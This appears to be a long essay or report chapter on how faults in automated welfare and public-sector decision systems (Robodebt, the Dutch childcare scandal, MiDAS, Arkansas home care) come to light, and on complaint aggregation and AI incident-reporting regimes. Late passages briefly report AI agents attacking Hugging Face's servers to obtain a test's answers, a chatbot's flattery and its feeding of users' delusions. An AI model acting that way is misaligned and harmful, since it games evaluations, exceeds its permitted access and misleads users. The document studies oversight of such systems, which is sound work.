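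A special anti-fraud team made suspects of another group of parents without using the model. It investigated childminder agencies and treated their customers as a group. In 2014 it stopped payments to parents who used an agency in Eindhoven, without first establishing that any of them had done wrong. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, objected on behalf of many of the parents. The tax administration delayed its replies, in some cases for years, and withheld documents that they needed.

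The National Ombudsman took up 232 of these families' cases. Its report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2017), found the treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation. The tax administration accepted much of the criticism but did not pay. Its own legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, had also concluded in a memo that March that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Managers did not follow her advice, and the memo did not become public for more than three years.

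Some district judges tried to soften the all-or-nothing rule for parents who went to court, but the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, held for years that the law left no room for a smaller recovery. The tax administration could therefore answer complaints by citing binding precedent. The court did not change its position until 23 October 2019, when it allowed officials to weigh whether full recovery was proportionate, even though the wording of the law had not changed. In 2021 the court published a review of its own decisions, acknowledged that it had kept to its harsh line for too long, and apologised.

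By then the newspaper *Trouw*, the broadcaster RTL and two members of parliament had been pursuing the matter for over a year. Their work helped connect the Eindhoven families with parents elsewhere. A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in public. Its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), blamed the tax administration, ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the next month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and compensation has taken years.

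Removing one element at a time helps separate the algorithm's share of the harm from everyone else's. Without the risk model, the anti-fraud team would still have stopped the Eindhoven parents' money, and the recovery rule would still have turned small gaps in paperwork into large debts. With the model but a proportionate rule, parents without Dutch nationality would still have faced extra scrutiny, which is a serious wrong, but a missing receipt would have cost far less. The model made the burden discriminatory, but it was catastrophic because of the recovery rule and the officials and judges who upheld it.

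### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' reports with employers' and automatically accused people of fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court set out how former claimants said it worked. When the records differed, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person had stopped using after finding work. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system found that they had committed fraud. It also spread earnings evenly across weeks, the mistake at the centre of Robodebt.

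A finding of fraud carried a penalty of four times the disputed benefit, on top of repayment and interest. A claimant whom MiDAS accused of taking $2,000 too much would owe $10,000 before interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds without first going to court.

Claimants objected to the agency and appealed to administrative law judges, but many did not learn of the accusation until the deadline for an appeal had passed. The agency was also hard to reach because it had cut staff when it introduced the software. The state's Auditor General later found that most calls to its help line went unanswered. Judges could cancel individual findings on appeal, but MiDAS kept producing new ones.

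In April 2015 lawyers for claimants and a trade union sued in federal court. The agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone that August. The timing suggests the lawsuit contributed to this change, though the agency was also facing complaints from lawyers and politicians. A 2017 settlement required the agency to review past cases.

The reviews revealed how bad the findings had been. The agency first re-examined 22,427 automated findings and reversed 93 per cent. A wider review in 2017 separated cases by how much people had been involved:

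| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Share found to be wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

The first review covered fewer cases, which probably explains the difference between 93 and 85 per cent. Unlike the overturn rates in Medicare Advantage, these rates do not depend on who appealed, because the agency reviewed the cases itself. The comparison between the rows is weaker because staff may have handled different kinds of cases, but human involvement still did not make the findings reliable.

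Grant Bauserman brought the lawsuit that established a right to compensation. In December 2014 the agency told him that he owed nearly $20,000. He protested, but the agency took his tax refunds in June 2015. He sued on 9 September, and three weeks later the agency voided its finding. That settled the original dispute but not what the state owed him and others for the damage.

The courts took another seven years to answer it, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The state argued that the plaintiffs had sued too late, and the Michigan Court of Appeals agreed. The Michigan Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2019, holding that the time limit ran from when the agency took the money. In 2022 it ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages from the state for violating their right to due process under Michigan's constitution. The state then settled for $20 million, which a judge approved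 in January 2024. If one justice in the majority had voted the other way, many people would have got their money back but nothing for the bankruptcies and lost homes that followed.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled and older people who would otherwise need a nursing home. Until 2016 a nurse visited and decided how many hours each person should receive. Nurses can differ, so the state had a reasonable case for a more consistent method. From January 2016 a nurse instead entered answers to a long questionnaire, and an algorithm used some of them to place the person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

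Many people's hours of care fell sharply although their condition had not improved. The Verge's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed. Her care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. When she asked why, the nurse could only tell her that the computer had decided it.

People in this position could see the harm immediately, unlike many of the Michigan claimants, but they had no explanation to challenge. The assessing nurse could no longer choose to add hours, and an appeal about one person's care was a poor way to examine software that nobody at the hearing understood.

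Calls to Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, showed that the cuts were part of a pattern. Its lawyer Kevin De Liban sued in federal court over the state's inadequate explanations, and in state court over the way it had adopted the algorithm. The litigation let Legal Aid question state officials and Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who had helped develop the method. Two faults came to light only then. The software company that implemented the algorithm had used a version that ignored diabetes, and it had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours.

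The court stopped the algorithm for a different reason. Arkansas law required the state to tell the public about a significant new rule and invite comments, but the state's published notice had not mentioned that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgment. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the people who had sued. In May 2018 a trial judge barred the state from using the algorithm at all until it followed the required procedure.

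The claimants therefore won without having to prove that the allocation was medically wrong, which would have taken far more evidence. But winning on procedure does not guarantee a better system. Arkansas could still adopt another algorithm after proper notice, and it introduced a new assessment system in 2019. Legal Aid connected the cases, paid for the lawsuits and found out what was in the software, which none of its clients could have done alone.

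### How long correction took, and whether these systems were AI

The table gives the time from the first known objection by affected people, or by a tribunal hearing their cases, to the end of the faulty practice. There were probably earlier objections that nobody recorded.

| System | What the software did | First known objection | Practice ended | Time | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
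| Robodebt | Averaged income and raised debts | Tribunal cases, 2016 | November 2019 | About 3 years | Test case and Solicitor-General's advice |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Scored applications for review | Parents and their lawyer, 2014 | October 2019, for the recovery rule | About 5 years | Highest administrative court, under public pressure |
| MiDAS | Compared records and found fraud | Claimants' protests, by December 2014 | August 2015, for findings by software alone | 8 months or more | Agency's decision, after a federal lawsuit |
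| Arkansas home care | Sorted people into groups with fixed hours | Calls to Legal Aid, early 2016 | May 2018 | Over 2 years | State court |

In Australia, the delay is longer if counted from internal warnings, because government lawyers had raised the legal problem five years before the practice ended. Harm also continued after the practices ended. Michigan was the fastest to stop its automated findings, but after stopping, it took two years to finish reviewing old ones and eight and a half years to get its compensation settlement approved.

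In three of these systems, the agency counted a missing answer against the claimant. The Australian agency recorded a debt when a person did not answer, the Michigan agency recorded fraud, and a missing receipt could cost a Dutch parent a year's benefit. Harmed people often stay silent for reasons unrelated to guilt, so such a rule produces wrong decisions where voice is weak. In Arkansas, the nurse's answers were enough to cut a claimant's hours, so the cut did not depend on the claimant's silence.

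Only the Dutch risk model learned from data in the way people now usually expect of AI. Robodebt used division and subtraction. MiDAS mostly followed fixed rules for comparing records, and the Arkansas algorithm was a fixed set of categories that researchers had derived from data on earlier patients. All four arguably fit the OECD's broad definition of AI, but a reader could reasonably call only the Dutch model AI.

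Carney could find the fault in Robodebt by comparing a simple method with the legislation. With a modern machine-learning model, a tribunal member might have no rule to read and would need test results for many claimants to show that the model was wrong. An agency, however, can rerun a model on thousands of past cases in an afternoon, and Australian officials needed to do far less than that to understand averaging. The main obstacles in these cases were institutional and did not depend on complicated software. Officials misled an ombudsman, left legal advice in draft and kept using a method after losing hundreds of cases over it.

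### Cases that do not become scandals

All four systems are famous because their faults were severe, lasted a long time and eventually came out. A sample chosen that way can't show how often welfare software goes wrong or how long a typical fault lasts. Suppose 100 systems develop serious faults. Staff fix 70 within weeks, 10 become scandals after four years, and nobody ever discovers the other 20. Someone who studied only the scandals would wrongly conclude that faults normally take four years to correct and are always corrected eventually.

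Faults that agencies fix quickly leave few records, but some are well documented. When school exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise the A-level grades that decide university places. The algorithm lowered 39 per cent of the grades that teachers had proposed, and the results were published on 13 August. After protests, the government replaced the standardised grades with the teachers' grades on 17 August. Students were as unable to leave the system as benefit claimants are, because they could not get their results from anyone else, yet the government corrected the fault within four days of publication.

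The students' position differed from that of welfare recipients in ways we would expect from Schoppa's argument about shared harms. Hundreds of thousands of students received their results on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' expectations. Parents, schools and universities took their side, and every member of parliament had affected families in their constituency. Robodebt's letters went out over several years to people whom ministers were mentioning alongside welfare cheats. Ofqual also had substitute grades ready, because schools had already submitted their own.

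Amsterdam found the errors in its welfare model even earlier. MIT Technology Review's *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, a model the city built to choose which benefit applications to investigate. Tests showed that an early version wrongly flagged migrants more often, and the developers adjusted the training data to correct this. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned it that November.

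A council representing benefit recipients had opposed Smart Check from the beginning, but the decisive evidence came from the trial, which compared groups without waiting for individuals to complain. The officials had also agreed in advance what would count as failure, and they had not yet budgeted for savings from the model, as Australia had with Robodebt. The case shows that errors can be corrected without a long delay even when the people affected have little power. It doesn't show that pilots usually work this way, since agencies rarely publicise the pilots whose results they ignored.

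### The United Kingdom's test and New Zealand's suspensions

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is now testing a model for a task much like Smart Check's. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the model helps identify claims for Targeted Case Review, in which officials check whether claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, are receiving the right amount. The department says the model only helps select cases and that staff will make all decisions. Researchers have warned that the model could disadvantage some groups of claimants.

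On 9 October an MP had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were correct, and how the results differed by protected characteristics such as race and disability. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied on 22 October that it did not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with the November disclosure, because a review is not a fraud investigation. But the reply gave no breakdown by group and did not mention the test, so an MP relying on it could easily have concluded that AI played no part in choosing whom to check.

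Human decisions protect against the worst of what happened in Michigan, where software could accuse someone of fraud without anyone looking at the file. They protect less against unfair selection. Dutch officials also made the decisions after the risk model had chosen the cases, and parents without Dutch nationality still faced more checks. If two groups make mistakes equally often but the model sends one for review twice as often, even flawless reviewers will find twice as many mistakes in that group. A model trained on those results could then learn to rate that group as riskier.

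The way claims are selected for review also matters to people whose claims are correct. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), reviewers found 20 per cent of the claims they checked in 2024–25 to be incorrect, which was below the department's expectation. The other four in five people reviewed had correct claims. If the new model doubled the success rate to 40 per cent, the department could find the same number of incorrect claims with half as many reviews, and the number of people reviewed despite having correct claims would fall by five-eighths. That is a strong argument for using a good model, but the department has not published the results needed to judge whether this one is good, including whether it works well for every group.

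Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review. Their *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* is the first empirical study of the programme, which the department has been expanding since 2022. They expect the programme to reach millions in the coming years. The department already checks a random sample of claims every year to estimate fraud and error. Running the model on that sample would test it better than waiting for complaints, because it would show whom the model would have selected and how often it would have been right.

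New Zealand's payment suspensions in 2026 had a more ordinary explanation. A law that took effect on 2 March requires the Ministry of Social Development to check at least once every 52 weeks that people receiving certain payments still qualify. Drawing on reporting by the broadcaster RNZ, News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026) traces two failures to this law. Its list of payments exempt from suspension left out the Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating, so when the ministry reviewed a pensioner for something else, the winter payment could stop too. This affected 14,862 pensioners and veterans between 1 May and 7 August. The Prime Minister and the Social Development Minister apologised on 18 August, about three and a half months after the first payments went wrong.

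The other failure affected people who had returned their forms as the ministry asked. So many forms arrived at once that staff did not process them all before the deadline, and some payments stopped. The Prime Minister said yes when asked in Parliament whether automated decisions and the new reviews had avoided wrongly cancelling main benefits through delays or errors. The Social Development Minister also told Parliament that no main benefits had been wrongly cut. Two days after she spoke, the ministry confirmed that it had suspended some payments by mistake and said it had since restored and backdated them all.

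Nobody has reported that a model chose these people or misjudged their claims. But the government had planned to automate parts of the reviews to free up staff. An opposition MP blamed an automated system that sent out more notices than people could handle, while the ministry blamed its backlog. Both may be right, since software can send reminders faster than staff can read the returned forms. The ministry could not say how many people had lost a main benefit or for how long, because that information was scattered across individual client files.

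## Institutions that turn separate complaints into evidence

Complaints are often scattered, so an organisation can settle each one without anybody learning that the same fault has harmed other people. This is the aggregation problem, and it is hardest to overcome when only the organisation holds all the complaints.

The UK Post Office's Horizon scandal shows how long this can hide a fault. Horizon was accounting software, not AI, and it reported shortfalls at local branches that had not lost any money. Evidence at the public inquiry showed that the Post Office knew of problems when it introduced Horizon in 2000. According to Computer Weekly, when sub-postmasters complained, the Post Office still told them that the software had no faults and that nobody else was having trouble. Prosecutors took more than 900 sub-postmasters to court using evidence from Horizon.

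In 2004, while his branch was showing losses, Lee Castleton suspected a wider fault and phoned other sub-postmasters. Computer Weekly reports that the Post Office spent about £300,000 to defeat him in court over £27,000, and he went bankrupt. Another sub-postmaster kept a second set of records and worked out from them that selling certain stamps by debit card made the till count other items twice. He told the helpline and his area manager, and Fujitsu, which supplied the Horizon accounting system, contacted him, but nobody warned other branches (Computer Weekly describes his evidence to the inquiry). In 2019 a group of 555 sub-postmasters proved in the High Court that Horizon caused unexplained shortfalls.

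### Testing reports for a pattern

Someone who collects complaints from the start could find a pattern sooner, but needs a way to tell how many are too many. A group that makes up half of a lender's applicants should send about half of the complaints even if the lender treats everyone alike. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, built a statistical test on this comparison. For each group G, let μ⁰ be its share of everyone the system deals with, and μ its long-run share of reports. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to refute, is

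μ < β × μ⁰

The person running the test chooses β. If β is 1.5, the null hypothesis is that the group's share of reports is less than 1.5 times its share of the population.

Reports arrive one at a time, and waiting for a large sample would leave people exposed to the harm. But anyone who repeats an ordinary test after every report will eventually get a false alarm. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, α, however often someone checks. Their most reliable version works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. A score starts at 1, and each report multiplies it by

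1 + λ × (X − βμ⁰)

X is 1 if the report comes from group G and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the bet, λ, is between 0 and 1, and the method adjusts it as reports arrive. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets lose on average, so the score is unlikely to ever grow large. The test raises an alarm when the score passes the number of groups divided by α.

Suppose a benefits agency has 2,000 claimants in group A and 8,000 in group B. It wrongly refuses 240 people in each group, which is 12 per cent of A and 3 per cent of B. One in ten of those people reports the refusal, so each group sends 24 reports. With β at 1.5, the test is whether A sends more than 30 per cent of reports. With α at 5 per cent and two groups, the score has to pass 2 / 0.05 = 40.

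To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose λ stays at 1. Each report from A then multiplies the score by 1.7, and each report from B multiplies it by 0.7. After 44 reports, half from each group, the score is (1.7 × 0.7)²² ≈ 46, so the test has raised an alarm about A. If only 30 per cent of reports came from A, the average multiplier would be 0.3 × 1.7 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 1, and the score would not tend to grow.

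The alarm shows that A sends too many reports, which could mean that its members suffer more harm or that they complain more readily. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues assume that the group files at most b times as many reports per harm as the population overall. Its members then suffer harm at no less than β/b times the average rate. If b is 1.25, the alarm implies that the agency wrongly refuses A's members at least 1.2 times as often as the average claimant. The true figure in the example is 2.5 times.

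Nobody can check b from the reports alone. The assumption also guards only against groups that complain more than others, so the test is weakest for the groups that complain least. Suppose A's wrongly refused members are a quarter as likely to report as B's, and A sends 6 reports while B sends 24. A's share of reports is then 20 per cent, the same as its share of claimants, and the test detects no disparity even though the agency wrongly refuses A's members four times as often as B's.

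It can also miss a fault that harms everyone equally, because it looks for differences between groups. Robodebt's income averaging mainly harmed people with irregular earnings, so a test that compared men with women, or one age group with another, might have missed the harm. A test that grouped people by how much their earnings varied would have been much more likely to find it.

### What the test found in vaccine and mortgage data

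Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports from the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) and ran the test on them in the order they had arrived. They compared 29 groups by age and sex, with α at 10 per cent and β at 2. The test raised an alarm about men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and about boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later medical studies confirmed that young men were at the highest risk.

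The researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, and they didn't adjust for how often each group develops it without a vaccine. VAERS also contains more than voluntary complaints, since manufacturers and health professionals must report some events. The result is still good evidence that the pattern was present in the reports early on and could have been found by analysing them by age and sex.

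The mortgage test was harder. Journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities in 2019 US mortgage approvals, even among applicants with similar finances. No reporting system existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated one for three of the largest lenders, with 115 groups. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, although the applicant's credit score, which the public data leave out, may have justified the refusal. They then varied who would complain.

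| Who is likeliest to report | Average reports before the first alarm (β = 1.2) | True risk in the group found, relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 |
| All refused applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 |
| Refused applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 |

At this setting the betting test found groups at much higher risk even when the wrong people were complaining. Stricter settings took far longer, and with β at 1.8 the test needed more than 16,000 reports on average under the first pattern of reporting. A quicker test was less dependable. In one set of trials, where people with poor finances reported most, it raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but it flagged groups because they complained more, and they were on average only 5 per cent more likely than others to suffer the harm.

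### Estimating silence from duplicate reports

The test would work better if its users knew how often each group complains. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) gives a way to estimate this for street problems such as fallen trees. A neighbourhood that sends few reports may have few fallen trees or few people who report them, and the paper proves that a count of reported trees alone can't separate the two. The method therefore uses duplicate reports of the same tree. The first report shows that the tree is there, and the speed at which more follow shows how readily people in that neighbourhood report such problems.

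If further reports arrive at random at a steady rate, the estimate of that rate is

λ = number of further reports / total time spent waiting for them

Observation of each tree starts at the first report and ends when the city inspects the tree or a fixed period runs out. The average delay before a first report is then 1/λ. (This λ is unrelated to the size of a bet.)

Suppose two neighbourhoods each report 50 fallen trees, and the city takes ten days to inspect each one, so the trees in each neighbourhood wait a total of 500 days. During that time, residents of the first neighbourhood send 100 further reports of the same trees, or 0.2 per tree per day, which implies that a fallen tree there is first reported after five days on average. Residents of the second send 25, or 0.05 per tree per day, which implies an average delay of 20 days. If unreported trees disappear after ten days, the chance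 that a tree is never reported is e⁻² ≈ 14 per cent in the first neighbourhood and e⁻⁰·⁵ ≈ 61 per cent in the second. The 50 reported trees in each would then imply about 58 fallen trees in the first and 127 in the second.

In New York, Liu and colleagues applied a fuller version to 223,416 requests about street trees between 2017 and 2020. They accounted for the type of problem, the tree's condition and the inspector's risk score. The estimated delay before the first report of a hazardous tree was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage to roots or pavements, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Some neighbourhoods reported comparable problems three times as fast as others. Reporting rates were higher in neighbourhoods with higher incomes and larger shares of graduates and white residents.

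Counting from when the problem arose, which includes these delays, the city typically resolved the highest-risk cases within two days in Manhattan and fourteen in Queens. Its parks department was considering inspecting slow-reporting areas without waiting for calls and giving priority to problems that had probably gone unreported the longest.

The method suits public problems that several people can see independently. Liu and colleagues caution that it does not easily handle private ones, such as bed bugs in a flat. A letter that stops someone's benefit is private in this sense, because no passer-by can report it too. The method might work for a chatbot that gives thousands of users the same wrong answer about an election date, if somebody recognises their reports as duplicates. Where cities keep no record of duplicates, *Scaling the Queue* (2026) instead uses an estimate based on residents'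 income, education and English proficiency. That estimate assumes that people's background is linked to how they complain, whereas duplicates measure their actual behaviour.

### Ombudsmen and complaint databases

Unlike a statistical test, an ombudsman can demand the files behind complaints and compare them. Some can also start an inquiry without waiting for a complaint. Northern Ireland's ombudsman used this power to examine 100 disability benefit files, and in 2021 reported systemic maladministration. The ombudsman for UK government departments has traditionally had to wait for an MP to pass on a complaint. Both kinds of inquiry depend on honest answers, which Australia's ombudsman did not get about Robodebt.

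Databases take in far more complaints, but each one gets less scrutiny. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has received more than 17 million complaints about banks, lenders and credit agencies. It passes each complaint to the company, which must respond. This helps individuals, and HeraldNet's *A victory for consumers in the age of Trump* reports that more than 75,000 people had got money back by about 2019.

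In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) contrast the CFPB's complaint database with VAERS, whose staff look for vaccine side effects that are reported unusually often. They knew of no enforcement action or law that had come from patterns in the CFPB's complaints, although academics who analysed the complaints together had found troubling trends. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) sees more value in the database and argues that obstructing complaints undermines law enforcement.

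In 2026 the CFPB made it harder to complain and to see what others had complained about. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026) reports that from February people had to click through three extra pages before filing. On 14 August the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing complainants' own accounts and the charts that summarised the data. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations* (2026) notes that the law still requires the bureau to maintain the database itself.

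A test like that of Dai, Gradu and their co-authors requires knowing who uses the service and how much reporting rates could differ. The CFPB argued that the accounts were an unrepresentative and one-sided sample, and AFSA, a lenders' trade association, agreed in *The CFPB Addresses Database Flaw* (2026) that a complaint is "a claim, not a finding". Both points are correct about any single account, but the test does not need a representative sample or verified stories.

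Mass filing is a more serious objection. JD Supra's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* counts nearly five million complaints about credit reports in one year, and industry groups blame bots and credit repair firms for some of them. A firm that files thousands of complaints for paying clients would invalidate any assumption about reporting rates. The extra pages may deter some mass filing, though they also burden honest complainants. Hiding complainants' accounts does not deter it, and it removes the part of a complaint that describes the fault. The National Consumer Law Center's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database* objects that the public can no longer use the data to hold companies to account.

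Car safety shows that a database of complaints can lead to action if somebody studies it. In February 2022 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into unexpected braking in about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints in nine months, fewer than one for every thousand cars. But in 2007 the same regulator had considered investigating General Motors cars and decided against it, and the company did not recall them for faulty ignition switches until 2014. By then, according to a count by The New York Times, drivers had sent the regulator more than 260 complaints over eleven years about GM cars switching off while moving. The company's compensation fund later accepted 124 claims for deaths.

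Few people complain to regulators about chatbots. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) takes complaints about almost any business and shares them with other law enforcers, but does not settle individual cases. WIRED obtained 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT that the FTC received between January 2023 and August 2025. Most were about ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription, but a handful described delusions or paranoia. With hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT, so few complaints can show that a kind of harm exists but are almost no help in estimating how common it is. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to supply information about companion chatbots, but press reports and lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers more likely prompted the orders than these complaints did.

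Users had described similar delusions on Reddit in the spring of 2025, but OpenAI responded less decisively than it had to the flattery that April. Dai, Raji and their co-authors suggest that this was partly because likes and reposts on Twitter had given a rough count of how many people shared the complaint about flattery, whereas Reddit users and magazine writers told long individual stories about delusions. The researchers acknowledge that the delusions were also harder to fix, since OpenAI could not remove them just by restoring an earlier model.

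Volunteers can also collect evidence without waiting for a regulator. In Mozilla's RegretsReporter project, people used a browser extension to record YouTube videos they wished they had not seen. The results showed that YouTube's recommendations supplied a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people outside the English-speaking world were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything. FairFare, which pools drivers' records of what ride-hailing companies pay them, has had a clearer effect. Dai and colleagues credit it with helping drivers organise and directly influencing legislation.

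### Reporting flaws and incidents in AI systems

People who find a fault in an AI model often do not know where to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting channels run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Someone who finds a trick that defeats the safeguards of several companies' models may have to report it to each company separately, because recipients seldom pass reports on.

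*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) had already proposed a shared system with standard report forms and legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. FLARE-AI puts part of this into practice. After consulting 49 experts, its researchers built a form that can send one report to several developers and databases, but they have not yet shown that companies fix faults sooner as a result.

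Such systems suit testers better than the people a deployed AI acts on. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and how the person accessed it. A claimant with a letter from a benefits agency usually knows none of these.

Governments have begun to require companies to report incidents themselves. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main laws. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within fifteen days, or within ten if someone dies and two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so an incident involving a risk model like the one the Dutch tax administration used could qualify.

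The duty does not yet help claimants much. The European Parliament (2026) voted in June to postpone the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and the change became law in July. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents under a separate duty. The amended Act also lets the EU's AI Office receive reports about the systems it supervises, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

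California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but only to developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include death or injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. Members of the public can also report them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition.

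The first well-known test of SB 53 showed how high that threshold is. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. A state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. In November the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

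If software wrongly stops 10,000 small payments, no single case may look serious enough to report, even though together they do great harm. Sidhu and colleagues list measuring the harm one model spreads across many people as an open problem. The European Commission's draft report form also asks mainly how an incident affected users, and in a benefits system the user is the agency rather than the person receiving payments.

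Companies also cannot report what they do not notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Those services had engineers watching them and business customers who would quickly notice a failure, so automatic monitoring may well miss a larger share of the harm that AI does to individuals.

Aviation offers a model for getting people to report their own mistakes. NASA collects confidential safety reports for the US aviation regulator, which makes it safer for pilots and other staff to admit errors. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to add two aviation practices to the EU's AI rules: separating incident reports from legal liability, and giving investigations to an independent body. AI has no equivalent of aviation's specialist investigators,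 as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out, so most AI incident databases rely on news stories and voluntary reports. Separating reports from liability would probably produce more of them, but might also make it harder for injured people to use them in court.

### Checks that do not wait for a complaint

The US food-assistance programme, SNAP, reviews random samples of its decisions, so it finds wrongful refusals even among people who never appeal. Each month, states draw one sample of households that receive benefits and another of households whose applications they refused or whose benefits they stopped or suspended. For the second sample, reviewers check whether the decision was right and whether the state followed the correct procedure, including giving proper notice. Federal staff then recheck some cases.

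The sample of households that receive benefits gets more attention because it produces the payment error rate, which was 10.93 per cent of benefits in the 2024 fiscal year (9.26 per cent in overpayments and 1.67 per cent in underpayments). This rate leaves out everyone a state turned away. Under a 2025 law, states with high payment error rates will have to pay part of the cost of benefits from late 2027. A state that becomes stricter could therefore lower its rate while wrongly refusing more people.

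Random sampling also fails if the reviewers have a stake in the result. The federal government published no national payment error rate for 2015 or 2016, after finding that many states had biased their own reviews.

AI companies can analyze more conversations than any team of reviewers could read. Anthropic's Clio groups conversations with Claude by subject, and Claude labels each group, so staff can study patterns of use without reading individual chats. This kind of analysis does not depend on complaints, so it can find harm in conversations that users liked, as Sharma and colleagues did in their study of Claude conversations.

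But the company decides what to look for and what to publish. Its analysts also can't see what happens after a conversation ends, such as whether the person followed the advice or whom it hurt. Removing names does not guarantee privacy. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive details from data that organisations had tried to anonymise.

| Channel | Main cost | What it covers | Who controls it | Privacy |
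|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint database | Complainants' time | Harm that people notice and report | Regulator | Published accounts may identify people |
| Ombudsman | Skilled staff for each inquiry | Complaints, and sometimes topics the office chooses | Independent office | Staff see full files in confidence |
| AI flaw reports | Expert time to find and sort flaws | Mostly faults that testers can reproduce | Usually the provider | Few channels allow anonymity |
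| Incident-reporting laws | Companies' monitoring and paperwork | Severe harm that the company recognises | Provider reports to a regulator | Reports may contain users' data |
| Random case review | Staff time for each file | Any recorded decision, including those nobody contests | Agency or outside reviewers | Reviewers read full files |
| Analysis of conversations | Computing, after the tool exists | All conversations, but not their consequences | Provider | Grouping lowers the risk but does not remove it |

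Random review works best for finding common faults, and complaints work best for finding rare ones. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions and a fault makes one in a thousand wrong. A random sample of 400 has a 67 per cent chance of containing none of the 1,000 wrong decisions (0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67). If 6.3 per cent of the people harmed complained, the agency would receive 63 complaints. But if another fault made a fifth of all decisions wrong and nobody noticed, the agency would receive no complaints, while a review of the sample would find about 80 errors.

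A sample of decisions can also show what share of the people wrongly decided against complain, which complaints alone cannot. If reviewers found 80 wrong decisions and five of the people affected had complained, the complaint rate would be about 6 per cent. For a similar fault, 63 complaints would then suggest roughly 1,000 wrong decisions. Because this estimate rests on only five complainants, the true number could be anywhere from about 450 to 3,000. Doubling the sample would narrow the range to about 560 to 2,100 if the proportions stayed the same.

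## Institutions that can compel a correction

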